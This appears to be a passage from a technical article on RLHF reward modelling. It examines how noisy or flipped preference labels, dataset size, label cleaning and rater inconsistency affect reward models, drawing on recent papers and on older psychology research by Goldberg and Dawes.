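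Flipping labels affected the reward models' confidence much more than their accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that as more labels were flipped, the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. This happened fastest on two datasets, one of which was HH-RLHF, and they suspected that its labels were noisier to begin with. The predictions also became better calibrated. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. Better calibration is weak evidence of a better model here, because a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on such a test.

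Wu measured what share of preference labels had to be swapped to halve the average gap between chosen and rejected answers. The formula predicts about 25% for small gaps. Wu found 16% for the small model and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters. The average of these results is close to the prediction, but neither model matches it.

Raters are unlikely to catch these errors themselves. Wu also showed 50 online raters an answer they had just rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. The raters didn't notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials.

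Some datasets record how much better the chosen answer is, and for these, "noise" can mean something milder than a flip. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used labels on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some of the labels with random draws from the scale and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench:

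| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

A random label reverses the original preference only three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels, and replacing 75% reverses about a third. The results in the table are consistent with the flipping experiments but don't show greater tolerance of reversed labels. On a second benchmark, replacing 25% of the labels made no difference.

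They also moved labels up or down by one point at random. With every label moved, the average was 84.6%, as good as with none moved. This is less surprising given that a one-point shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie but never into "slightly worse". With a quarter, half or three quarters of the labels moved, the averages ranged from 80.8% to 82.9%, so differences of two or three points between these runs probably mean little.

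*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noise on a larger scale. Labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model differed from the noiseless labels in 33.6% of 300,000 cases, but the results still followed the same trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. The paper suggests that the fit was looser because the errors need more samples to average out.

### What the theorems guarantee

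Sun and colleagues argue that for many purposes a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, in which case shrunken margins don't matter. If the policy writes 500 answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, rescaling the scores doesn't change the choice as long as better answers still score higher. They call this property order consistency. Their argument fits random flips well, because flips change the probabilities but not the order. It applies less neatly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the gap between scores determines how much KL divergence a better answer justifies.

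They also assume, more realistically than a constant flip rate, that raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. This still preserves the order of the answers, because a rater is never more likely to be wrong than right.

Their formal result about noisy labels is rather narrow, though, because it requires the reward model to agree with the recorded labels more than 85% of the time. If 16% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 84%, so the result would narrowly fail to cover InstructGPT's data. They also prove that a neural network can learn Bradley–Terry scores from pairs labelled only once, but how fast it is guaranteed to learn depends on the number of dimensions in the text representation. With 2,000 dimensions and a fairly smooth reward, doubling the data lowers the guaranteed error by only about 0.1%. Reward models learn far faster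 in practice, presumably because people's preferences depend on far fewer dimensions.

Sun and colleagues simulated preference labels with error rates between 5% and 38% and compared Bradley–Terry training with a simpler method that labels each answer on its own as a winner or a loser. The Bradley–Terry models did better when under 10% of the labels were wrong, but the simpler method was more robust as errors increased.

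Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for DPO and similar methods. They consider a model that must learn to respond in one way to statements of one type and in the opposite way to statements of another. They assume that the model represents the two types as two clusters of points on a sphere, that labels flip independently at rate η, and that training stops early. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model gets almost no new cases wrong as long as

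η ≤ ½ − C √(log N / N)

where N is the number of labels and C is larger when the clusters are more spread out. The proof is again about averages. Flips multiply each cluster's average position by 1 − 2η, which moves it closer to the centre of the sphere but doesn't change its direction, while the chance variation shrinks as N grows. Solving for N gives the familiar 1/(1 − 2η)², apart from a logarithm.

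The guarantee is not directly useful because its constants are so large that N would have to exceed ten million even if no labels were wrong. But in simulations with only 200 to 2,000 labels, accuracy still followed the predicted pattern. It stayed high with tight clusters until η was fairly close to one half, and declined much sooner with diffuse clusters.

Im and Li saw the same contrast when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on two sets of statements about an AI's wishes. The model tolerated more flipped labels on statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" than on statements about a "desire to remove safety precautions". Its internal representations separated the first set well and the second poorly. An instruction-tuned version separated both sets better and was more robust to flips, while a smaller model was worse at both. The same labels can therefore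 be adequate for one model and too noisy for another. These tasks are simpler than choosing between two long answers, and the theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning in which new feedback arrives during training.

Clear preferences also help. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much true reward you lose by always choosing the answer the reward model scores highest. With no assumption about how clear the preferences are, reducing the model's squared error 100-fold lowers this bound less than 5-fold. If the best answer nearly always wins by a wide margin, the same reduction in error can lower the bound almost 100-fold, because small errors in the scores rarely change which answer comes first.

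### When random errors stop cancelling

The derivation used one flip rate for every pair. Suppose instead that raters can recognise plain language at a glance but have to read carefully to check relevance, so 5% of labels flip on plainness and 40% on relevance. In the two-feature example, the reward model would learn a weight of 0.36 for plainness and 0.22 for relevance, although the true weight of relevance is three times that of plainness. It would wrongly score an irrelevant answer in plain language above a relevant but stiff one. This would happen even though every flip rate is below one half and no rater favours irrelevant answers, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

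Wu found that the effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which labels were wrong. He swapped 30% of the HH-RLHF labels in two ways. Most of the signal survived when he swapped the pairs with the widest margins, but almost none survived when he swapped those with the narrowest. In the second case, the small model reversed its original preference on 40% of pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. Both swaps are harsher than what careless raters do, since every chosen pair got the wrong label. But the two datasets had the same average flip rate, so the different results limit a remark by Im and Li, who expect their theorem to hold with the average rate when the rate varies between examples.

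Corrections designed for randomly flipped labels can fail when the flips follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that depended on answer length and favoured shorter answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length, a version of DPO with a built-in noise correction did worse than ordinary DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a model to predict which labels are flipped from features such as length. That worked on artificial flips. With real raters, it would be hard to tell a flipped label from an unusual but sincere preference.

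Cancellation also becomes impractical as the flip rate approaches one half. The formula requires 100 times as many labels at 45% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At 50% the labels carry no information about which answer is better, and *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a Bradley–Terry reward model then performs at random. Its scores may still follow a pattern, such as answer length. In Wu's experiment, training on labels that were half wrong raised the correlation between scores and length to 0.39, from 0.16 with the original labels. Above 50%, a reward model learns to prefer the worse answer, and this can happen for particular kinds of answer when raters share an error.

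Finally, errors can't cancel if the model memorises them. In the two-feature example with 25% flips, once the weight for relevance has settled, each wrong label still pulls on it with a strength of 0.63, and each right one with only 0.37. A large reward model can reduce its loss further by adjusting the score for some accidental detail of each mislabelled pair, such as an odd phrase. This lowers the loss on the training data, but the adjustments are useless or harmful on new answers. Stopping early helps because the model tends to learn the features that many pairs share first, since their combined pull is usually the strongest. Im and Li's guarantee covers only this early phase.

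There is some evidence that memorisation needn't be severe in ordinary training. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every label with a random one, their model hardly improved over five passes, even on the training data. But with the original labels, the same method predicted the exact point on the scale for about 85% of the training pairs and only 55% of new ones, so it had learned some details that didn't carry over.

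## What more data buys, and what better data buys

If random errors cancel out over many comparisons, RLHF may work simply because developers collect so much data. Early measurements gave this some support. According to Shen and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues found in their work on summaries that reward-model accuracy rose by about 1.1% with each doubling of the data, up to 65,000 comparisons. Meta found that accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million comparisons when it developed Llama 2, a language model released in 2023.

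If each doubling of the data brings the same gain, though, further gains soon become expensive. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 takes 1,000 new labels, but getting the same improvement when starting from 64,000 takes another 64,000.

### Doubling four public datasets

The gain also depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues measured it on four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. The largest gains came from SafeRLHF, which deals with harmful requests. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by 2.4% to 4.7% each time the data doubled, depending on the model. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF, reward models reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of the comparisons. On every dataset, models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

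Those figures are for adding comparisons from the same source. On RewardBench, where more data often didn't help, the choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback produced the best reward models for chat at every size, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. In one example, a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF beat one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

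SafeRLHF's lead was on safety tasks, the subject of its comparisons, so the lead is better evidence that relevant data helps than that careful labelling does.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether HH-RLHF might be redundant because many of its pairs contain two similar answers. They trained some reward models only on dissimilar pairs and others on random samples of the same size. Dissimilar pairs often helped the smallest model, with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

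### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of data volume on a far larger scale in *WorldPM*. They collected votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the reply with more net votes as the preferred one. This produced about 15 million pairs, over 90 times as many as in Anthropic's early dataset. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on a single pass through the pairs, and tested them on data from outside StackExchange.

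More data clearly helped on adversarial tests, which pair a sound answer with one that looks good but has a serious flaw. The flawed answer may be off topic, for example, or contain a factual error that the testers inserted. Test loss fell steadily with more data at all three model sizes.

In objective tests, the reward model has to pick the correct answer to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and science. How much the extra labels helped on these tests depended on the model's size. The 1.5-billion model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on one coding test and on following instructions, but got worse on another coding test and on hard science questions. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six. All three models got the same extra labels, so the smaller ones must have been less able to learn from them.

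More data didn't help on subjective tests, which measure how well a model predicts the preferences of people or an AI judge. The researchers used votes from Chatbot Arena, expert ratings and judgements by OpenAI's GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or rose, and the model with 72 billion parameters did no better than the one with 7 billion. This weakens the case that the volume of data explains RLHF's success, because predicting what people prefer is what a reward model is mainly for.

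Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their reward model was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of those where they preferred the shorter one. As training went on, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and slowly rose on the second. The model was learning to rely less on length, so it would score lower on any test whose judges like long answers.

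They checked this by adjusting the subjective scores for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter model then did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help, and they did not determine why. Using test loss as the measure may be part of the reason. Test loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise as a model becomes more confident about pairs on which people disagree, even if the model picks the same answers as before.

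A further test used the reward models to choose the best of 256 answers from a chatbot, and an AI judge scored the choices. On the Arena Hard benchmark, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, scores kept rising until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, which has no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs. Whether more data appeared to help therefore depended partly on how the judge weighed length.

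### What forum voters have in common

Before choosing StackExchange, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models in per cent. RM-Bench is another general test, covering chat, code, mathematics and safety.

| Source of the votes | Chatbot Arena preferences | Objective questions | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
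|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

Reward models trained on the same number of pairs performed very differently. A model trained on StackExchange data scored 15 points higher on RewardBench than one trained on Quora data, and a model trained on Reddit votes predicted Chatbot Arena preferences little better than chance.

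More surprisingly, a reward model trained only on mathematics questions predicted preferences in general chat as well as one trained on the whole of StackExchange (last row). A model trained only on the programming site did equally well, at 63.3%. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject. A narrower reading is that voters on all these sites reward much the same things, such as a reply that is correct and answers the question. Either way, comparisons on one subject can be useful on many others, which helps explain how a modest dataset can cover requests that nobody rated.

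The forum votes were also a good starting point for ordinary preference data. The team took reward models with and without the forum training and trained them further on public datasets of different sizes. These are the results for the 72-billion model, adjusted for style:

| Later training data | Chatbot Arena preferences, without and with forum votes | Mathematics, without and with forum votes |
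|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 64.8%, 66.7% | 69.9%, 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1%, 66.9% | 72.8%, 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1%, 68.9% | 79.4%, 83.0% |

Fifteen million votes added less than 2 points to the prediction of people's preferences and between 4 and 7 points in mathematics, with the smallest gains for the largest later dataset. Without the votes, scores were 3.3 points higher on preferences and 9.5 points higher in mathematics with 800,000 comparisons than with 7,000. This is only a rough check on the effect of volume, because the datasets differ in much more than size.

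The policy also did better on all five of the team's in-house tests when the reward model used in reinforcement learning had first been trained on the forum votes. The gains ranged from 1.1 points for open questions to 7.9 for code.

### The square root of a logarithm

Accuracy matters mainly because a better reward model can lead to a better policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by three researchers at MIT, gives a formula for how much better. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

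√(min{log M, K})

If we sample answers whose quality follows a bell curve and keep the best one, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.2, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because exceptional answers are rare. When n is large, the best of n answers is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

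The number of comparisons limits how many answers a policy can learn about. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In the researchers' simplified model, they provide no information about any other answer, so a policy that learns from them can do no better than pick the best of those 2M.

The KL budget also limits the choice. Always picking the best of N answers moves the policy about log N − 1 nats from its starting point, so the number of candidates that a budget of K nats allows grows like e^K. The tighter of the two limits determines the gain, so the formula takes the minimum.

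Raising the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises log M from 8.0 to 12.6. If the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the gain then grows by a factor of only √(12.6 / 8.0), or about 1.25.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. A small chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. This gave up to 300,000 comparisons for training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The trained models then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the gold model scored the chosen answers.

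For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, one proportional to √M explained 80%, and one proportional to M explained only 57%. This confirms that returns diminish sharply, but the top two fits are too close to determine the exact shape. The advantage of √(log M) over log M was clearer for the two larger models, at least when the labels contained no noise.

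When Bradley–Terry errors altered 33.6% of the labels, the square-root curve still explained about 95% or 96% of the variation. These errors are milder than flipping a random third of the labels, because most of them occur between answers of nearly equal quality.

Measured gains may not grow by exactly a quarter, because the fitted curves include a constant as well as the square-root term. The formula also can't hold literally in these experiments. Picking the best of 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL budget of about 8 nats, and log M already reaches 8 at about 3,000 comparisons. Under the formula, more data should have added nothing beyond that point, but the gains kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons.

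A likely reason is that most of the labelled answers are irrelevant to a new prompt. The full formula accounts for this by using log(pM) instead of log M, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, 300,000 comparisons count as only 3,000. The hundredfold increase in labelling then improves the result by about half instead of a quarter, which is still a small gain for that much extra work.

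Because the gain grows so slowly with more labels, noise also reduces it only slightly. At a 25% flip rate, a noisy label is worth about a quarter of a perfect one, so 300,000 noisy labels would be equivalent to 75,000 clean ones. Using 75,000 instead of 300,000 in the basic formula lowers the gain by only about 6%. If this is right, RLHF tolerates noise partly because the last few hundred thousand labels add little to the gain.

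The theory makes an important simplification by treating the quality of each answer as independent of every other, whereas real reward models learn from features that many answers share. The experiments used real reward models, so they don't depend on this assumption, but they involved no human raters or reinforcement learning. The researchers name both as the next things to test.

### Three raters on one pair, or one rater on three

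Developers with a fixed budget can buy many hasty labels, a few careful ones or some of each. Jacob Hilton, the WebGPT researcher, describes these options as a curve of quality against quantity, and asks how likely a given curve is to produce an aligned model. If developers need a lot of data, they have to delegate, which means choosing raters well, checking their labels and guarding against deliberate errors. If a little is enough, they could examine every example closely and perhaps even consult the public about it.

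Hilton sees arguments for and against needing more labels. Larger pretrained models learn from fewer examples, and label quality may matter mainly in the last few rounds of training. But a reward carries very little information, and developers may also want to supervise hard, specialised tasks directly, which would require more labels as models take on more of these tasks.

One part of this question has a definite answer. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong at random and there is money for three labels. Should three people label the same pair, or each label a different pair?

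By the formula for random flips, a label with flip rate η is worth (1 − 2η)² of a perfect label. At a flip rate of 30%, each label is worth 0.4² = 0.16 of a perfect one, so three labels on three different pairs are worth 0.48.

If all three people label the same pair, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. The chance of that is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

The majority label is therefore worth (1 − 2 × 0.216)², or 0.32. Recording whether the vote was unanimous or split raises this to about 0.37, still less than 0.48. Repeated labels reduce the dataset's error rate from 30% to 22%, but the reward model learns less from them overall.

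This assumes new pairs are free. If preparing a new pair costs about as much as labelling it, labelling new pairs is as good value as asking three people about the same pair. Above that price, asking three people is better value. Chatbots can produce new answers for almost nothing, but a realistic prompt from a medical specialist may cost more than several labels.

Measuring precisely how opinion divides on one pair takes many more labels. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that when between 30% and 70% of people prefer one response, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels, depending on the confidence required.

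### What repeated labels are good for

Repeated labels can also show which pairs to throw away. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used them this way for HelpSteer2, a small dataset with unusually careful labels. Three to five people judged most pairs on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, and wrote down their reasons. They couldn't call a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

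The researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where these three judgements were still far apart and another 22% where the three averaged roughly zero, which left about 7,100 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that increase was inevitable, since removing disagreements always raises agreement.

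The better evidence for HelpSteer2 comes from the reward models trained on it. RewardBench includes a set of difficult chat comparisons, Chat-Hard, in which the worse answer often looks attractive. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters scored over 80% on Chat-Hard after training on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% after training on HH-RLHF, which has more than 20 times as many comparisons.

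The two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so careful labelling can't explain all of the difference in results. The starting model also contributes a lot. The best reward model trained on the 7,100 pairs scored 94.1% overall on RewardBench, but the chatbot it started from scored 84.0% when testers simply asked it to judge the answers.

Small, careful datasets don't always give better results either. In WorldPM's results table, RLHFlow's 800,000 comparisons beat HelpSteer2 on both measures, though HelpSteer2 did better on a test of harmlessness, with 69% against 60%.

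### Removing and reversing suspicious labels

Few developers can afford to have several people judge every pair, so some use reward models to find bad labels in existing data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the examples in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher on average even though they had trained on the opposite label.

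They then sorted the pairs by this average, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next 20% were right about half the time, and the rest worked well. Reversing the labels in the lowest 20% made those pairs useful for training.

Sorting the data this way would give a similar result even if no label were wrong, so the result doesn't prove that the lowest 20% are mostly errors. Suppose raters are evenly split between long and short answers purely by taste, and the ten models happen to lean slightly towards long ones. The lowest 20% will then be pairs where the rater chose the short answer. A model trained only on these pairs will learn to prefer short answers, so it will do worse than guessing by the original models' standard.

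Wang, Zheng and colleagues found stronger evidence by asking GPT-4 to label their validation data. Its labels matched the originals on only 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54% of those near zero, and 96% of the 500 with the highest. Many of the suspicious labels were therefore probably wrong, unless GPT-4 has the same biases as the ten models.

The clearest preferences weren't the best training data either. When the researchers trained a model only on the 10% of pairs with the highest averages, the training loss soon fell almost to zero, and the model learned surface patterns. It did better when they softened the labels, so that it wasn't trained to predict any preference with complete certainty.

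In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the labels in HH-RLHF against eight existing reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. This avoids judging the data with models trained on the same labels. The scores of all eight models conflicted with 7% of the labels, and the scores of at least five conflicted with another 19%.

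Three people then looked at 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. When the original label contradicted both the output of all eight models and the judgement of the three people, it was a plain mistake 64% of the time. In one of these mistakes, a user said board games were a great idea for a date and asked for other activities. The original rater preferred a reply that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

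Other doubtful labels had different causes, so the researchers treated them differently. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight models' predictions. Among the pairs about harmful requests, they removed those whose labels matched few of the models' predictions, because often both answers were bad and the rater had been forced to pick one. They kept the pairs that seemed to reflect differences in taste.

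When trained with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, a policy using the cleaned data won or tied against one using the original data on 77% of 100 test prompts. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged the responses. With three other training methods, the figure was between 71% and 73%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because ties count as successes and the sample is small.

Such an improvement is plausible because correcting a few labels can help as much as collecting many more. Suppose 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong at random, and that reversing the 7% fixed a real error every time. The share of wrong labels would fall to 18%, and each label would carry about 64% more signal, which is the same benefit as collecting 64% more labels of the old quality. However, the eight reward models had learned from other preference data, so some of the improvement may come from copying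 the preferences in that data instead of recovering what Anthropic's raters meant.

WorldPM ultimately casts doubt on this kind of filtering. It used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to remove forum pairs in which the winning reply got the lower score. Filtering Quora's votes raised the RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, slightly above the score for unfiltered StackExchange, but filtering StackExchange added only half a point. The paper attributes the smaller gain to StackExchange's stricter moderation, which leaves fewer bad votes to remove.

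Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained models on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had removed. Those models scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, so reversing all their choices would have given 80% to 84%. They conclude that a filter mainly keeps the pairs that match the preferences built into it, and they chose to treat contradictory votes as real differences of opinion. That seems reasonable for matters of taste, but it is less convincing for votes on a proof or a piece of code, where the more popular reply can be wrong.

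Another approach is to remove close pairs, regardless of which response was labelled better. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF and kept only the pairs whose two responses it scored very differently. They report that policies trained this way did as well as or better than those trained on all the data, so cleaner labels could make up for having fewer of them. GPT-4's judgements are consistent with close pairs having noisier labels. It agreed with fewer than half of the original labels on the fifth of pairs with the smallest score gaps, compared with 83% on the fifth with the largest.

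Forum votes don't show the same pattern. Wang, Lin and colleagues grouped StackExchange pairs by the difference in votes. Training on pairs decided by one or two votes gave 80% on RewardBench, compared with 85% for pairs decided by eleven or more. On RM-Bench the narrow wins gave the better result, 75% compared with 71%. A narrow win doesn't necessarily mean that the replies are close in quality, since most replies on the site get fewer than ten votes. Discarding close pairs could also remove the examples a reward model needs to learn fine distinctions.

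### Arranging the same number of comparisons

Developers can also change which answers they compare, without buying more or better labels. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a model write answers as a tree. Several answers share an opening, then branch into different continuations, which may branch again. In the onion example, two answers might both begin with the fact that cutting breaks the onion's cells, then one might continue with the irritating gas and the other with the smell.

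The researchers compared these trees with the usual method, in which the model writes every answer separately. GPT-4 rated about 20,000 comparisons for each method. After reinforcement learning, the policies trained with trees won 74% of the contests in general conversation, 63% in school mathematics and 58% in summarising dialogues, an average of 65%. GPT-4 judged these contests too, so the win rates partly measure how well each policy learned GPT-4's preferences. Raters who skip the shared openings would also read about 21% less text.

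Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage by treating answers as points in a network. Comparisons connect some of the points, and similarity connects others, because a reward model tends to give similar answers similar scores. To rank two answers that nobody has compared, the reward model relies on a chain of these connections, and every uncertain connection makes the ranking less certain. In their analysis, trees do better when the task is very varied and comparisons are scarce. Separate answers do better under other assumptions, and neither arrangement has an advantage in most of the cases they analyse.

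These results are hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that comparisons across different prompts work better, because answers to the same prompt are usually too similar. Trees make the answers even more similar, yet they also seemed to help. But a tree contains pairs that diverge early and pairs that diverge late, so it may offer a useful mix of broad and fine distinctions. Human raters would probably also find it much easier to compare two endings of the same answer than answers to two unrelated questions.

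## What quick judgements teach a reward model

More labels and cleaner labels help only if the raters' choices contain something worth learning. Even hasty choices do, perhaps because they are simple. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, and a rater who judges quickly relies on only a few cues, such as whether the answer is on topic and easy to read. Most people rely on much the same cues, and a model needs few examples to learn a rule that depends on few cues.

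These claims don't have equal support. The claim about examples follows from ordinary statistics, provided the model can already detect the cues. There is evidence that people share some cues, though they conflict on others. The idea that quick judgements in particular rest on few cues is mostly conjecture. People commonly assume that judging is easier than producing. The backflip illustrates this well, but recognising one in a short clip is little evidence that people can judge a medical answer in a minute.

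### Formulas that beat the judges they copy

Psychologists found long before RLHF that a formula fitted to a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' diagnoses only to check the results.

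The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they copied. Formulas fitted to only 86 patients and tested on the other 775 still did better 72% of the time.

Goldberg's explanation was that people have off days, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. His equations for the two correlations show how this works:

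formula = G × Rₑ

psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + skill that the formula misses

G measures how well the psychologist's formula agrees with the best possible formula, and averaged 0.68. Rₑ measures how well the best formula predicts the diagnosis, and averaged 0.46. Rₛ measures how well the psychologist's formula predicts his or her own ratings, and averaged 0.77. The psychologist's formula therefore has a correlation of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31, with the diagnosis. Multiplying by 0.77 lowers this to 0.24 for the psychologist's actual ratings, and the skill that the formula misses adds only about 0.04.

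Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked even better, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to the average didn't improve it, apparently because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A reward model both combines many raters' choices and fits a rule to them, so we shouldn't count these as two separate gains.

Neither method corrects mistakes that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a formula that copies their judgements will reproduce them.

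In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how much the judges' weights contribute. He compared formulas fitted to their judgements with formulas that gave each cue a random weight in the right direction, and with formulas that weighted every cue equally. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Formulas copying the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
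|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial task with three cues | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every task. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out the relevant cues and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. The exact weights matter little. For example, if two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.8 with a score that counts the second one double.

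This helps explain why reward models can still work when labels are quite distorted. In the earlier example, where labels flipped far more often on relevance than on plain language, the reward model learned weights of 0.22 for relevance and 0.36 for plain language, instead of 1.2 and 0.4. But its scores still have a correlation of about 0.76 with the true ones if the two features are unrelated and equally common.

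An important limit of the comparison with RLHF is that a reward model has to find the cues itself in raw text. Goldberg's psychologists worked from 11 scores somebody had already chosen, and Dawes set the direction of each cue himself. A reward model can find cues from so few labels only because of what it learned in pretraining, and it may also find cues nobody intended.

### An example with three cues

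Suppose raters respond to three things: whether an answer addresses the question (worth 1.2 points to them), whether it is polite (0.6) and whether it is clear (0.4). These three yes-or-no cues give eight kinds of answer, and so 28 pairs of different kinds. A reward model that treated each pair separately would have 28 preferences to learn, but one that adds up the cues has only three weights to learn. Every label comparing two different kinds of answer helps it estimate at least one of those weights.

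A blunt, muddled answer that addresses the question scores 1.2, while a polite, clear answer that doesn't address it scores 1.0. With a gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 55% of raters will choose the relevant answer. But a reward model that has learned the three weights will score the relevant answer higher every time. If users care most about relevance, the reward model will therefore be right about all such pairs, and more accurate than the individual raters.

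The reward model also turns slight errors that raters share into consistent ones. Suppose two answers both address the question, but one is polite and muddled while the other is blunt and clear. The gap is again 0.2, this time in favour of the polite answer. If clarity actually serves users better, 45% of the raters choose correctly, but the reward model always scores the polite answer higher because it doesn't reproduce the raters' inconsistency.

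Raters can be quite inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their choices between chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their first choices. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first rated one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. If the two choices are independent and all pairs in a group are equally hard, a 73.9% repeat rate means people make their usual choice about 85% of the time. A rule that always made the usual choice would therefore match their first choice about 85% of the time, while their own second choice matches it only 74% of the time. For slight preferences, the figures are 71% and 59%. The sample is tiny, but this is the effect Goldberg described.

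### How few cues are enough

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested the few-cues idea most directly, in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They trained a sparse autoencoder on each of seven preference datasets, using the differences between the two answers in each pair. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents data as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each autoencoder had 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

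The researchers predicted the raters' choices from these features alone and compared the predictions with those of a reward model given the full text. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and the reward model 0.766. Averaged over the datasets, about four features per pair recovered 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

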